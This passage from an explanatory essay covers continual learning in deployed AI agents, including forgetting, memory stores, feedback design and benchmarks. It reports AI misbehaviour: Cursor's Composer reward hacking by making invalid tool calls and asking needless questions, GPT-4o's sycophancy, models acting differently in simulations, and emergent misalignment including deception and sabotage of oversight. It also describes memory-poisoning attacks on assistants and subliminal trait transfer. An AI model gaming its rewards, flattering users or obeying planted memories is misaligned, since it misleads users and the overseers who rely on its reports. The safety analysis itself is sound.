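The penalty protects only the skills covered by the data that the engineers used to estimate F. If the supplier estimates F from refund and warranty tickets, a weight that helps the agent refuse to reveal another customer's address may get a low F value and change freely. The formula also treats each weight separately, although networks store knowledge across many weights.

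*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, published in November 2026, describes a method based instead on how a change affects the network's outputs. After each task, the network goes through an offline "sleep" in which it processes that task's training data again and stores a compact record for each group of weights. When later training conflicts with the record, the method adjusts the training step. The finished model answers without the record, so using it takes no extra computing resources.

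How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from its earlier ones. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close to the original, while fine-tuning on examples from elsewhere can move it far away.

### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, November 2025) proposes a model built from the start to learn at several speeds. It compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. In an ordinary model, attention adapts to every new token, but the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The proposed model, Hope, has a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so one might update every thousand tokens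 and the next every ten thousand. The fast blocks learn and forget quickly, while the slow ones keep knowledge for longer.

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented this as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. An ordinary model lost its ability to translate Manchu when it learned Kalamang, but Knoche reports that a version with three speeds did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

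Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that the idea already existed and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He added that people still had to feed the model neatly packaged data, whereas a true continual learner would gather its own from new experiences.

Google's next paper partly supports him. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) write that Hope only postpones forgetting by moving knowledge into slower blocks, because the model still has to fit everything into the same number of weights. So before a fast block updates and loses what it held, their system adds a small set of new weights to a slower block and trains only those until the updated model answers as the old one did. In a later "dreaming" phase, the model writes its own practice material and learns from whatever improves its results.

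With this addition, Hope beat both the original version and the penalty method in tests where models with about three and eight billion weights had to learn new categories of text in stages. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) applied the design to image models. This is real progress on forgetting, but the category tests still use prepared data, so Liu's other objection still applies.

### How the stores compare

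| Store | Capacity | Cost | Can a person read it? | Distance from the tested version | Private or shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and procedures | Limited by the context window | Cheap to write, but the model rereads them every session | Yes | Weights unchanged; without the notes, the agent is the tested model | Either |
| Retrieved cases | Very large, though searches miss more as it grows | Cheap to write; a search for each request | Yes, if stored as text, but there may be too many to read | As for notes | Either |
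| Adapter | Moderate; older facts fade | A training run to write, very little to use | No | Can be large, but the operator can detach the adapter | Either |
| Memory module | Fixed | A small training step for each chunk of text | No | Can be large, but the operator can reset the module | Usually private to one session |
| Main weights | Largest | The most expensive to train and retest | No | No built-in limit | Usually shared |

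Because of cost, suppliers tend to store private lessons in text and shared lessons in weights. A supplier can keep a separate notes file for each of five hundred shops for almost nothing, but running five hundred full copies of the model would be very expensive. Fang and colleagues also think weights are best suited to knowledge that thousands of users will use.

Storing what the agent learns in shared weights means the supplier has only one agent to test, but any mistake the agent learns spreads to every shop. Private notes keep a mistake within one shop, but the supplier then has five hundred slightly different agents, and its tests don't exactly cover any of them.

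### Whether text is safer

The case for text rests on two distinctions from a June 2026 essay on LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and opaque if they can't. They are bounded if there is a limit to how far they can move the agent from the tested version, and unbounded if there isn't. Both distinctions are matters of degree. The essay argues that the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and opaque, and worse again when many copies of an agent share them.

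Text is easier to read than weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which is hard to locate in the weights, and cites this difficulty as one reason most deployed agents keep their memories outside them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a database, which matters when an operator wants to undo an update. But if an agent writes ten thousand notes and nobody reads them, its manager knows no more about what it has learned than if the same information were stored in an adapter.

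The claim that storing lessons as text limits how much an agent can change is weaker. Deleting the notes returns an agent with fixed weights to its tested state, but fixed weights don't guarantee much about its behavior while the notes are in use. One line telling a support agent to refund anything under $200 without checking would change its behavior more than many small adjustments to its weights.

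Text is also easy to copy. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read rules based on the experience of another model, Claude Sonnet 5. A shop could therefore change model suppliers and keep its agent's lessons. But the LessWrong essay points out that an agent with harmful goals could also spread them by copying its files to a new agent, without stealing any weights. The essay still treats opaque shared memory as the greater danger, which seems right because investigators can at least search for a copied file and read it.

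A more basic objection is that text may not be enough. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, is talking about the kind of learning that let people invent one field after another over thousands of years. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks that if they can, they will need to keep changing their weights. Models struggle with large bodies of interconnected ideas unlike anything in their training, and he doesn't believe that whole new sciences could be stored in a context window.

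Byrnes may be right about research that lasts for years, but ordinary jobs such as customer support don't require inventing a science, and for those the evidence favours text. The banking agent improved greatly with fixed weights, and the advantage of adapters nearly disappeared in the largest model Fang and colleagues tried. Another post in the LessWrong series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, calls for research that would make text the better choice in more cases. If weight changes turn out to be necessary for the hardest work, companies might keep those agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them. The essay calls this plausible, though uncertain, provided that competitors and regulators don't push companies the other way.

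A lesson can be moved after it is first stored. Hou and colleagues describe a system that collects skills in a library outside the model and later trains them into the weights, and they suggest moving the skills that are used often and across many tasks. The electronics shop's supplier could do the same at its monthly retraining. A better way to diagnose a faulty charger is a good candidate once it has worked in many shops for several months. The warning about the courier that damages parcels should stay in the shop's notes, because it may matter to no other shop and could be out of date by next month.

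## Choosing what the agent learns from

The feedback the electronics shop's support agent gets determines what it learns, wherever it stores what it has learned. Learning from star ratings makes it give refunds too freely, and it can learn the wrong lessons from better-chosen signals too.

### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Cursor has described its training on live feedback in unusual detail. The simplest case is Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer either accepts the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to make a reward out of that. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for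 showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises it makes no suggestion below that level. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length. But even in the simple version, the 25% is Cursor's judgement about how much interruption a programmer should put up with. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, the same keystrokes would train a model that interrupts whenever p is above 0.1.

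Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works on longer tasks, and its users rarely give such clear feedback. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the team looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output. He declined to describe the reward signal in Composer's main training.

Coding models normally practise in simulations, but Cursor also trains Composer on real users' reactions because people are much harder to simulate than computers. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. But a real user provides only one attempt at a task, and suffers if it goes badly. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer compares the attempts. So Cursor trains Composer in simulations until it is good enough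 for people to want to use it, and only then trains it on their reactions.

Cursor also uses a five-hour cycle so that nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training, not an older one. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor's tests before each release include CursorBench. In the live comparison that showed modest gains in kept edits and user satisfaction, Composer 1.5 also responded faster, with 10.3% lower latency.

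Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a better measure than a star rating, because the programmer has to work with the code afterward. But an agent could score higher on this measure by attempting only easy edits.

### Two reward hacks

Composer did learn something close to that. It is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the score. (Agents can also pick up reward hacks through their memory.)

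Composer works by calling tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An attempt with valid calls scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while one with an invalid call gets no score. Training therefore makes valid attempts less likely but doesn't discourage invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

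The other hack was asking needless questions, which engineers noticed when the share of edits fell. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward would have reversed the trend, so without a fix the agent would have made fewer and fewer edits.

In both cases, Composer learned to avoid being scored on work that was likely to score badly. A support agent might do the same by passing difficult tickets to a colleague or ending a conversation before the rating form appears.

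Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about reward hacking in deployment. They argue that real users complain when a model cheats, so each hack serves as a bug report, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. That seems right for programmers, who soon notice an agent that won't edit their code. It is much less true when the user benefits from the hack, since a customer of the electronics shop is unlikely to report a refund that was too generous.

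### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

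The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may like a flattering reply at the time but be worse off for it later.

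This was a scheduled update rather than continual learning. OpenAI's staff designed, trained, tested and chose to release it, as they did with the company's other major updates to GPT-4o. The lesson still applies to continual learning because the fault lay in the feedback, and an agent that retrains itself on thumbs-up ratings would learn from the same feedback.

The way the fault got through testing is also relevant to agents that learn in deployment. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial had a bias in common with the new reward. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

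An agent that learned faster would leave less time for that kind of warning. Three days passed between the end of the rollout and the start of the rollback. On a five-hour cycle, a company could release about fourteen new checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before, and it could hardly have experts spend long with each one.

### People who teach the agent on purpose

Nobody meant to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but some people deliberately try to shape what a system learns. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because users had coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages. Some of these were only Tay repeating text on command, so it isn't clear how much it had learned. But Tay showed that a system that accepts messages from everyone can be targeted by people who want it to behave badly.

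Ordinary businesses now try something milder, which is to plant recommendations in the memory of people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found 50 such attempts by 31 companies over 60 days. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and how well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time.

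Once a false memory is stored, it can strongly influence an agent's behaviour. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that got 91–97% of their tasks right with clean memories. With planted memories and no defences, 55–67% of their responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted. Memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users' messages.

An agent can learn to behave badly from records of things that really happened and turned out well. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemForm* with six models from different companies. In some of their experiments, all the records were of this kind, and the researchers changed only the context the records came from, which ones the agent kept, or the order in which it combined them into lasting memory. Each of these changes could make an agent behave badly. They counted only questions that the agent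 answered properly both without any memory and with a clean one, so they could attribute the failures to the altered memory.

The support agent could go wrong like this without an attacker. Suppose that during a recall of a dangerous charger, it refunds every charger without asking for a receipt. Each refund is correct, so a manager who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But if the agent's notes leave out the recall, it will keep refunding chargers without receipts after the recall ends. *MemForm* uses constructed cases, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

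### Narrow training with broad effects

Examples that train the weights are even harder to judge one at a time, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If a reviewer lets through some careless code, the agent may write slightly more careless code and also behave badly in work that doesn't involve code.

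Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked about other things, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When the model was instead trained on the same code with requests that said it was for teaching, it stayed well behaved in those tests. Nobody could therefore have identified the harmful dataset by reading the code alone.

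*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. That is closer to the support agent's situation, since the model saw only scores and no examples of bad answers.

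Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their view, training the model on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too. Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the data imply, or the training process itself. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the cause an open question.

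Some evidence is reassuring. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four models it tested, but the two whose sizes it gives also have over 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late, after a model had learned 93% of its task on average, so stopping training early usually avoided it. Early stopping is less useful for an agent that never stops training, because much of that training may be on tasks it has already mastered.

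Bad examples will also be a minority in most real feedback. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code they saw it only when three quarters of the examples were bad. Further training on 120 examples of secure code then removed nearly all of the misalignment.

But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing in good data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes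 with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a prompt about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in, but after 10,000 good examples, the rate with the Python instruction was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

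So if the support agent learned something bad from its charger tickets, the fault might show up only in conversations about chargers. A single overall score can also hide differences in how models misbehave. Domingues and colleagues tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, each trained on thirteen datasets, and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

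Training on star ratings is unlikely to make a support agent broadly malicious. Most of these experiments used large amounts of data that the researchers had made bad on purpose. The closest match to a deployed agent is probably a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding tasks. It deceived people more and was more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly malicious.

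### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a reviewer has even less evidence, because the training examples contain no visible trace of what the model learns from them. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes text about something else. A student model trains on that text and acquires the trait.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the teacher, until it mentioned owls in every answer about animals. They had it continue 30,000 lists of random numbers and discarded any output that contained anything besides digits and punctuation. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. When each student produced the numbers for the next, the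 tenth still mentioned owls 21.1% of the time. These percentages come from three such chains, and the researchers chose two of the teachers because more of their output passed the filter, so other teachers might give lower figures.

The effect is real but easily lost. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the adapter's rank and on the standing instructions. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions it had trained with.

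Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's trait shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires much the same shift. The trait rarely passes between different models because they represent ideas differently, although Vo and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary text passed a trait from one model to another.

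Suppliers commonly train an adapter on their own agent's past conversations. The teacher and the student are then the same model, and the effect occurs in this kind of training. If the old agent gave refunds too easily, removing every conversation about refunds might not remove the habit. This is a guess, because the experiments are mostly about favourite animals. Cursor is probably less exposed to the effect because it retrains all of Composer's weights.

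A model can also pick up a trait from scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had very small student models write invented words or numbers, which a judge scored. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, though the student saw only the scores. The shifts were tiny. To show the scale, Kim and Choi cite one that changes the relative odds of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

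A filter can't easily prevent subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways of preventing it require knowing the trait in advance.

### What an operator can choose

An operator controls which signals an agent learns from, which data to leave out, and whose opinions matter, even though the operator can't foresee everything the agent will learn from its feedback.

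Good signals tend to arrive late, because they reflect how things turned out. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since users will judge finished work. The electronics shop could check whether a customer writes again about the same problem within two weeks. It also has to account for cost, but if the supplier simply subtracts the amount of each refund from the reward, the agent will learn to turn away people with valid claims. It would be better for staff to check a random sample of conversations against the refund policy and to base the reward on their verdicts. Abandoned conversations and tickets passed to colleagues need a score too, or the agent may learn to produce more of them. The shop should also keep at least one measure out of the reward as an independent check.

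Text from strangers is the clearest example of what an agent shouldn't learn from. A web page or a tool's output may help the agent with its current task, but it shouldn't be able to write to the agent's memory. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes defences that label each memory with its origin and admit only verified ones, and others that check a memory when the agent retrieves it or is about to act on it. Pan and colleagues found that the defences they tried gave only partial protection.

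The operator can test whole batches of training data as well as individual examples. The supplier could train a trial copy of the agent on each month's conversations, or on those from one group of shops, and compare its behaviour with the current version. If the copy is worse, the supplier can drop the batch without finding out which examples were responsible. The tests should include conversations that resemble the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden faults there. If a model scores the tests, Kim and Choi's results are a reason to choose one from a different family.

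Customers who leave ratings more often have more influence on what the agent learns. Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations, 100 of which end in a refund. If 30% of the customers with refunds leave a rating and 5% of the others do, the shop gets 30 ratings from the first group and 45 from the second. A tenth of the customers then supply 40% of the feedback. The shop can measure how often each group actually leaves ratings and weight them so that each group counts in proportion to its size. It can also limit how much any one account contributes, which makes it harder for a coordinated campaign to skew the feedback.

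Weighting can't settle disagreements about what the agent should be like. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can suit everyone. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. The shop has an easier task because it, not its customers, decides the refund policy. It can still use the star ratings to choose conversations for a manager to read, including some with five stars, and let the agent learn from the manager's decisions.

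## Measuring what the agent has learned and forgotten

Suppose the electronics shop's support agent has been learning from a manager's decisions for three months. Staff check a random sample of conversations against shop policy and find that the share the agent handled correctly has risen from 62% to 78%. The agent may have learned a great deal, but the supplier may also have released a better model in that time, or the tickets may have become easier after the January rush of returns ended.

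### Running the agent with and without its experience

To find out, the shop can run the same agent on the same kind of tickets twice, once with its notes and once without. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the comparison as:

ΔP_t = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

P_stateful is the agent's performance at time t with its accumulated experience, and P_reset is its performance with that experience removed. If the agent has gained 16 points and now gets 78% right with its notes and 74% without them, the notes account for only 4 of those points.

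The test tickets have to be newer than the notes, or the notes may contain the answers. The shop also can't just replay old conversations, because what a customer writes next depends on what the agent said. It could send a random half of new conversations to a copy of the agent without notes, or have another model play the customers. If the supplier has also retrained the weights, the shop needs to test the old and new weights, each with and without notes.

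Two more controls help explain a gain. One copy of the agent gets the raw records of past conversations instead of notes. If it does just as well, the gain comes from having more history, not from the agent's choice of what to write down. Another copy gets a fixed set of documents to search, such as product sheets and policies. If that copy does just as well, the shop could have got the same gain by improving its documents, without having the agent learn.

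The tests should also include tasks where experience shouldn't help. Notes about faulty chargers are irrelevant to changing an address, so if the agent gets worse at changing addresses, the notes are probably interfering. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports such interference in agents that repair code. Over 12 rounds, the agents saved written lessons from several families of tasks. With the same set of lessons, looking up only those from the current family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the agent with separate memories beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and an agent with one common memory by 0.063, so the common memory was on average slightly worse than never updating the memory.

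### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Measuring forgetting takes scores from more than one date. Let R_j,i be the agent's score on task i after it has learned task j, and let T be the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean score on all the tasks at the end:

Average accuracy = (1/T) Σ R_T,i

Backward transfer compares each score at the end with the score when the agent had just learned that task:

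BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i)

The second sum leaves out the last task, since the agent has had no time to forget it.

Say the support agent learns to handle refunds, then warranty claims, then delivery problems, and scores 90%, 85% and 88% when it first learns each. After the third task, it scores 70% on refunds and 80% on warranty claims. Then:

BWT = ((70 − 90) + (80 − 85)) / 2 = −12.5 points

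Average accuracy = (70 + 80 + 88) / 3 = 79.3%

The average looks respectable, although the agent has become much worse at refunds. Backward transfer can mislead too. An agent that scored 50% on everything from start to finish would have a backward transfer of zero, because it never learned anything it could forget. Backward transfer can also be positive, for instance if learning about delivery problems helps the agent with refunds for parcels that never arrived.

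Small samples make both figures unreliable. If each score comes from 100 separate tickets, the standard error of each change is about 5.5 points. The 5-point fall on warranty claims could easily be due to chance, but the 20-point fall on refunds almost certainly isn't.

Even a real fall in performance may have nothing to do with learning. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents on 802 tasks as they gain access to more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. In one setting, the weights stay fixed and the agents carry no experience forward, yet they can still get worse at tasks they had solved before. The largest loss, a backward transfer of −34.7%, came from adding specialist agents. If the shop connects its agent to a new returns system in the same month that the agent writes new notes, only a run without the notes can separate the two effects.

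An agent's score can also fall while it still has the knowledge. The shop's supplier could check by retraining a copy of the agent on a handful of refund tickets. If the copy's score jumps back to nearly 90%, most of the knowledge was probably still there. Hou and colleagues describe a study in which freezing a model's lowest layers during training largely prevented this recoverable kind of loss. Safeguards can also weaken, but they need separate tests.

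### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 tasks written by more than 50 specialists. Each task has five levels. In one task, the agent helps a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the chip. Then it diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the chip for security approval and writes notices for customers who have already bought it.

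An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at level one and 37 at level five. An AI grader checks the work, and it agreed with human graders on 96.86% of a sample of 732 items.

The CLE Team tested agents that could keep notes and skills from one task to the next and partly choose what to keep. The team counts this as an early form of autonomy in learning. Each of the 17 combinations of model and agent software took the exam twice. In the first run, it could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work once.

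Claude Code with the model Opus 5 did best, clearing 42.17% of levels in the first run and 47.67% in the second. It finished 23.3% of the tasks in the second run. Across all 17 combinations, the median gain from feedback and one revision was 5.3 points. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 gained the most, going from 27% to 40.17%.

The gain mixes learning with retrying, because the second run offered both feedback and another attempt. A simple model shows how little retrying it would take. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing any level it reaches. The share of all levels it can expect to clear is:

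(0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵) / 5 = 27.7%

If a second attempt fixes one failure in eight, the chance of passing each level rises from 60% to 65%, and the share of levels cleared rises to 32.8%. GPT-5.6-Sol's actual share rose by a similar amount, from 27.83% to 33.17%. An agent might fix that many failures just by rechecking its work, so a run with a second attempt but no feedback would show how much the feedback added.

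The exam doesn't separate learning from prior ability either. Opus 5 may have done best because it was already better at the work. In the second run, the median pass rate among tasks that reached a level rose from 55% at level two to 80% at level five. This isn't clear evidence of learning, because most of the tasks the agent was bad at had dropped out by then. An agent can also use files from earlier levels in later ones, so it may succeed because it has the right file and not because it remembers anything.

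The CLE Team says that measuring what agents carry from task to task would require a matched run in which the agent loses its notes and skills before each task. That run would still not measure what the agent learned between the first and fifth levels of the same task. Measuring that would require resetting the agent before every level while leaving its files in place.

The October paper includes no results for models from the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable families, so it provides little evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026. It does compare three successive versions of a smaller Google model. In the second run, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cleared 23.5%, 33.67% and 30.67% of levels, respectively. The three-point drop from 3.7 to 3.8 could be chance.

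### An experiment with the missing control

As a baseline, Tablan and colleagues ran their banking agent with the same documents but without its memory. With Mistral Large, the success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17% when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. The 2.6-fold gain from corrections therefore started from a low base. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

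The timing of the gains is good evidence that the memory caused them. In the first round, when the memory started empty, the three versions that used Mistral Large solved 6, 5 and 9 of the 97 tasks. The version without memory stayed at about that level. The version with corrections solved 18, 16 and 23 in the next three rounds, and in total it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved.

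Tablan and colleagues also checked whether learning made the agent worse at some tasks. The version without memory solved 13 tasks at least once. The two learning versions solved 11 and 10 of those 13, but these losses are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Retention was measured as how often an agent that had solved a task solved it again in the next round. Sonnet 5 did so 83% of the time with corrections and 70% of the time without any memory. An agent that can solve a task once can often solve it again without remembering it, so the 83% alone does not show good memory.

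One common measure of reliability did not detect the learning. It counts a task only if the agent solves it in all four attempts, so an agent that fails at first and then learns the task perfectly gets no credit. All three versions with Mistral Large scored 3.1% on this measure.

The agent saw the same tasks four times, so it might have been storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customers' wording varied, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also point out that rules written by one model helped another, but this is weak evidence because stored answers would help another model too.

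Their own results suggest that the agent learned little it could use on new tasks. It attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so late in the first round its memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Yet its first attempts were no more successful than those of the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks have little in common. A support desk gets many near-identical tickets, so such rules could still help there, but a note about chargers probably won't make the shop's agent better at handling tickets about headphones.

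The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They ran each version only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs, but they have released their software and data for others to check.

### Testing on problems the agent hasn't seen

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without experience on problems that are related but not repeated. In one of its six sequences of problems, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. An agent that works out early that electronics prices are in cents can use this in later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

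The main measure is normalised gain:

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with and r_without are the same agent's average scores with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Dividing by the possible gain makes it easier to compare agents that start from different levels.

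The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in its context window. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record, 20.2% with a memory product called Mem0, and 7.8% with a notepad. A more elaborate system that kept a written playbook gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. So the shop should try giving its agent the raw records before paying for a more complex system. But the sequences have only 12 to 120 problems each, and a shop's records would outgrow a context window much sooner than they would outgrow a notes file.

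Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into the part from the first problem after a change, where only older knowledge can help, and the part from the problems that follow. GPT-5.4 with the full record gained almost nothing on those first problems. Most of its improvement came from learning again after each change.

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, whose models date from the spring or earlier. For newer models, the best evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays an obscure card-based board game ten times and takes notes. Its result is the better of its last two games, and its learning score is that result minus the result of a separate two-game run. This control is weaker than a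 full reset because a model can still learn something from the first of the two games.

In July 2026, the learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives after ten games than after two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The low gains in Continual Learning Bench therefore probably understate what current agents can learn. Epoch AI thinks its own test may understate it too, because an outside audit found that the set-up for notes held models back.

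### What a higher score leaves open

GPT-6 Astra's results in the board game rose sharply when it learned to exploit one card. The card let it avoid much of the planning the game was meant to test, such as managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The rules allowed this, and the best human player had used the card too. But anyone who saw only the score might have thought the model had mastered the whole game. Epoch AI then banned the card and tested the model again.

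Similarly, if the shop suspects that its agent has learned to please customers with refunds, it can test the agent on tickets where the customer plainly isn't entitled to one. An agent that has learned this shortcut will do much worse on these tickets than one that has learned the refund policy.

A gain from experience also doesn't show which lesson produced it. The experienced agent may have its old conversations, settings saved in its tools, and notes, and any of these could be responsible. The shop can remove one of them at a time and rerun the test, then do the same with each note. Forty notes would take forty more runs. This can still miss a lesson, because if two notes warn about the same courier, removing only one doesn't change the result. The method also doesn't work for individual lessons stored in the weights.

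The answer may also change as the agent keeps learning. *Always-On Agents* describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's written memories. The memories became more useful at first, then less so, until the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. The amount the model had written over time caused the decline, rather than any single entry. The shop should therefore repeat its comparison at every monthly retraining, and go back to an earlier notes file if the agent does better without the current one.

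## Whether an agent knows what it knows

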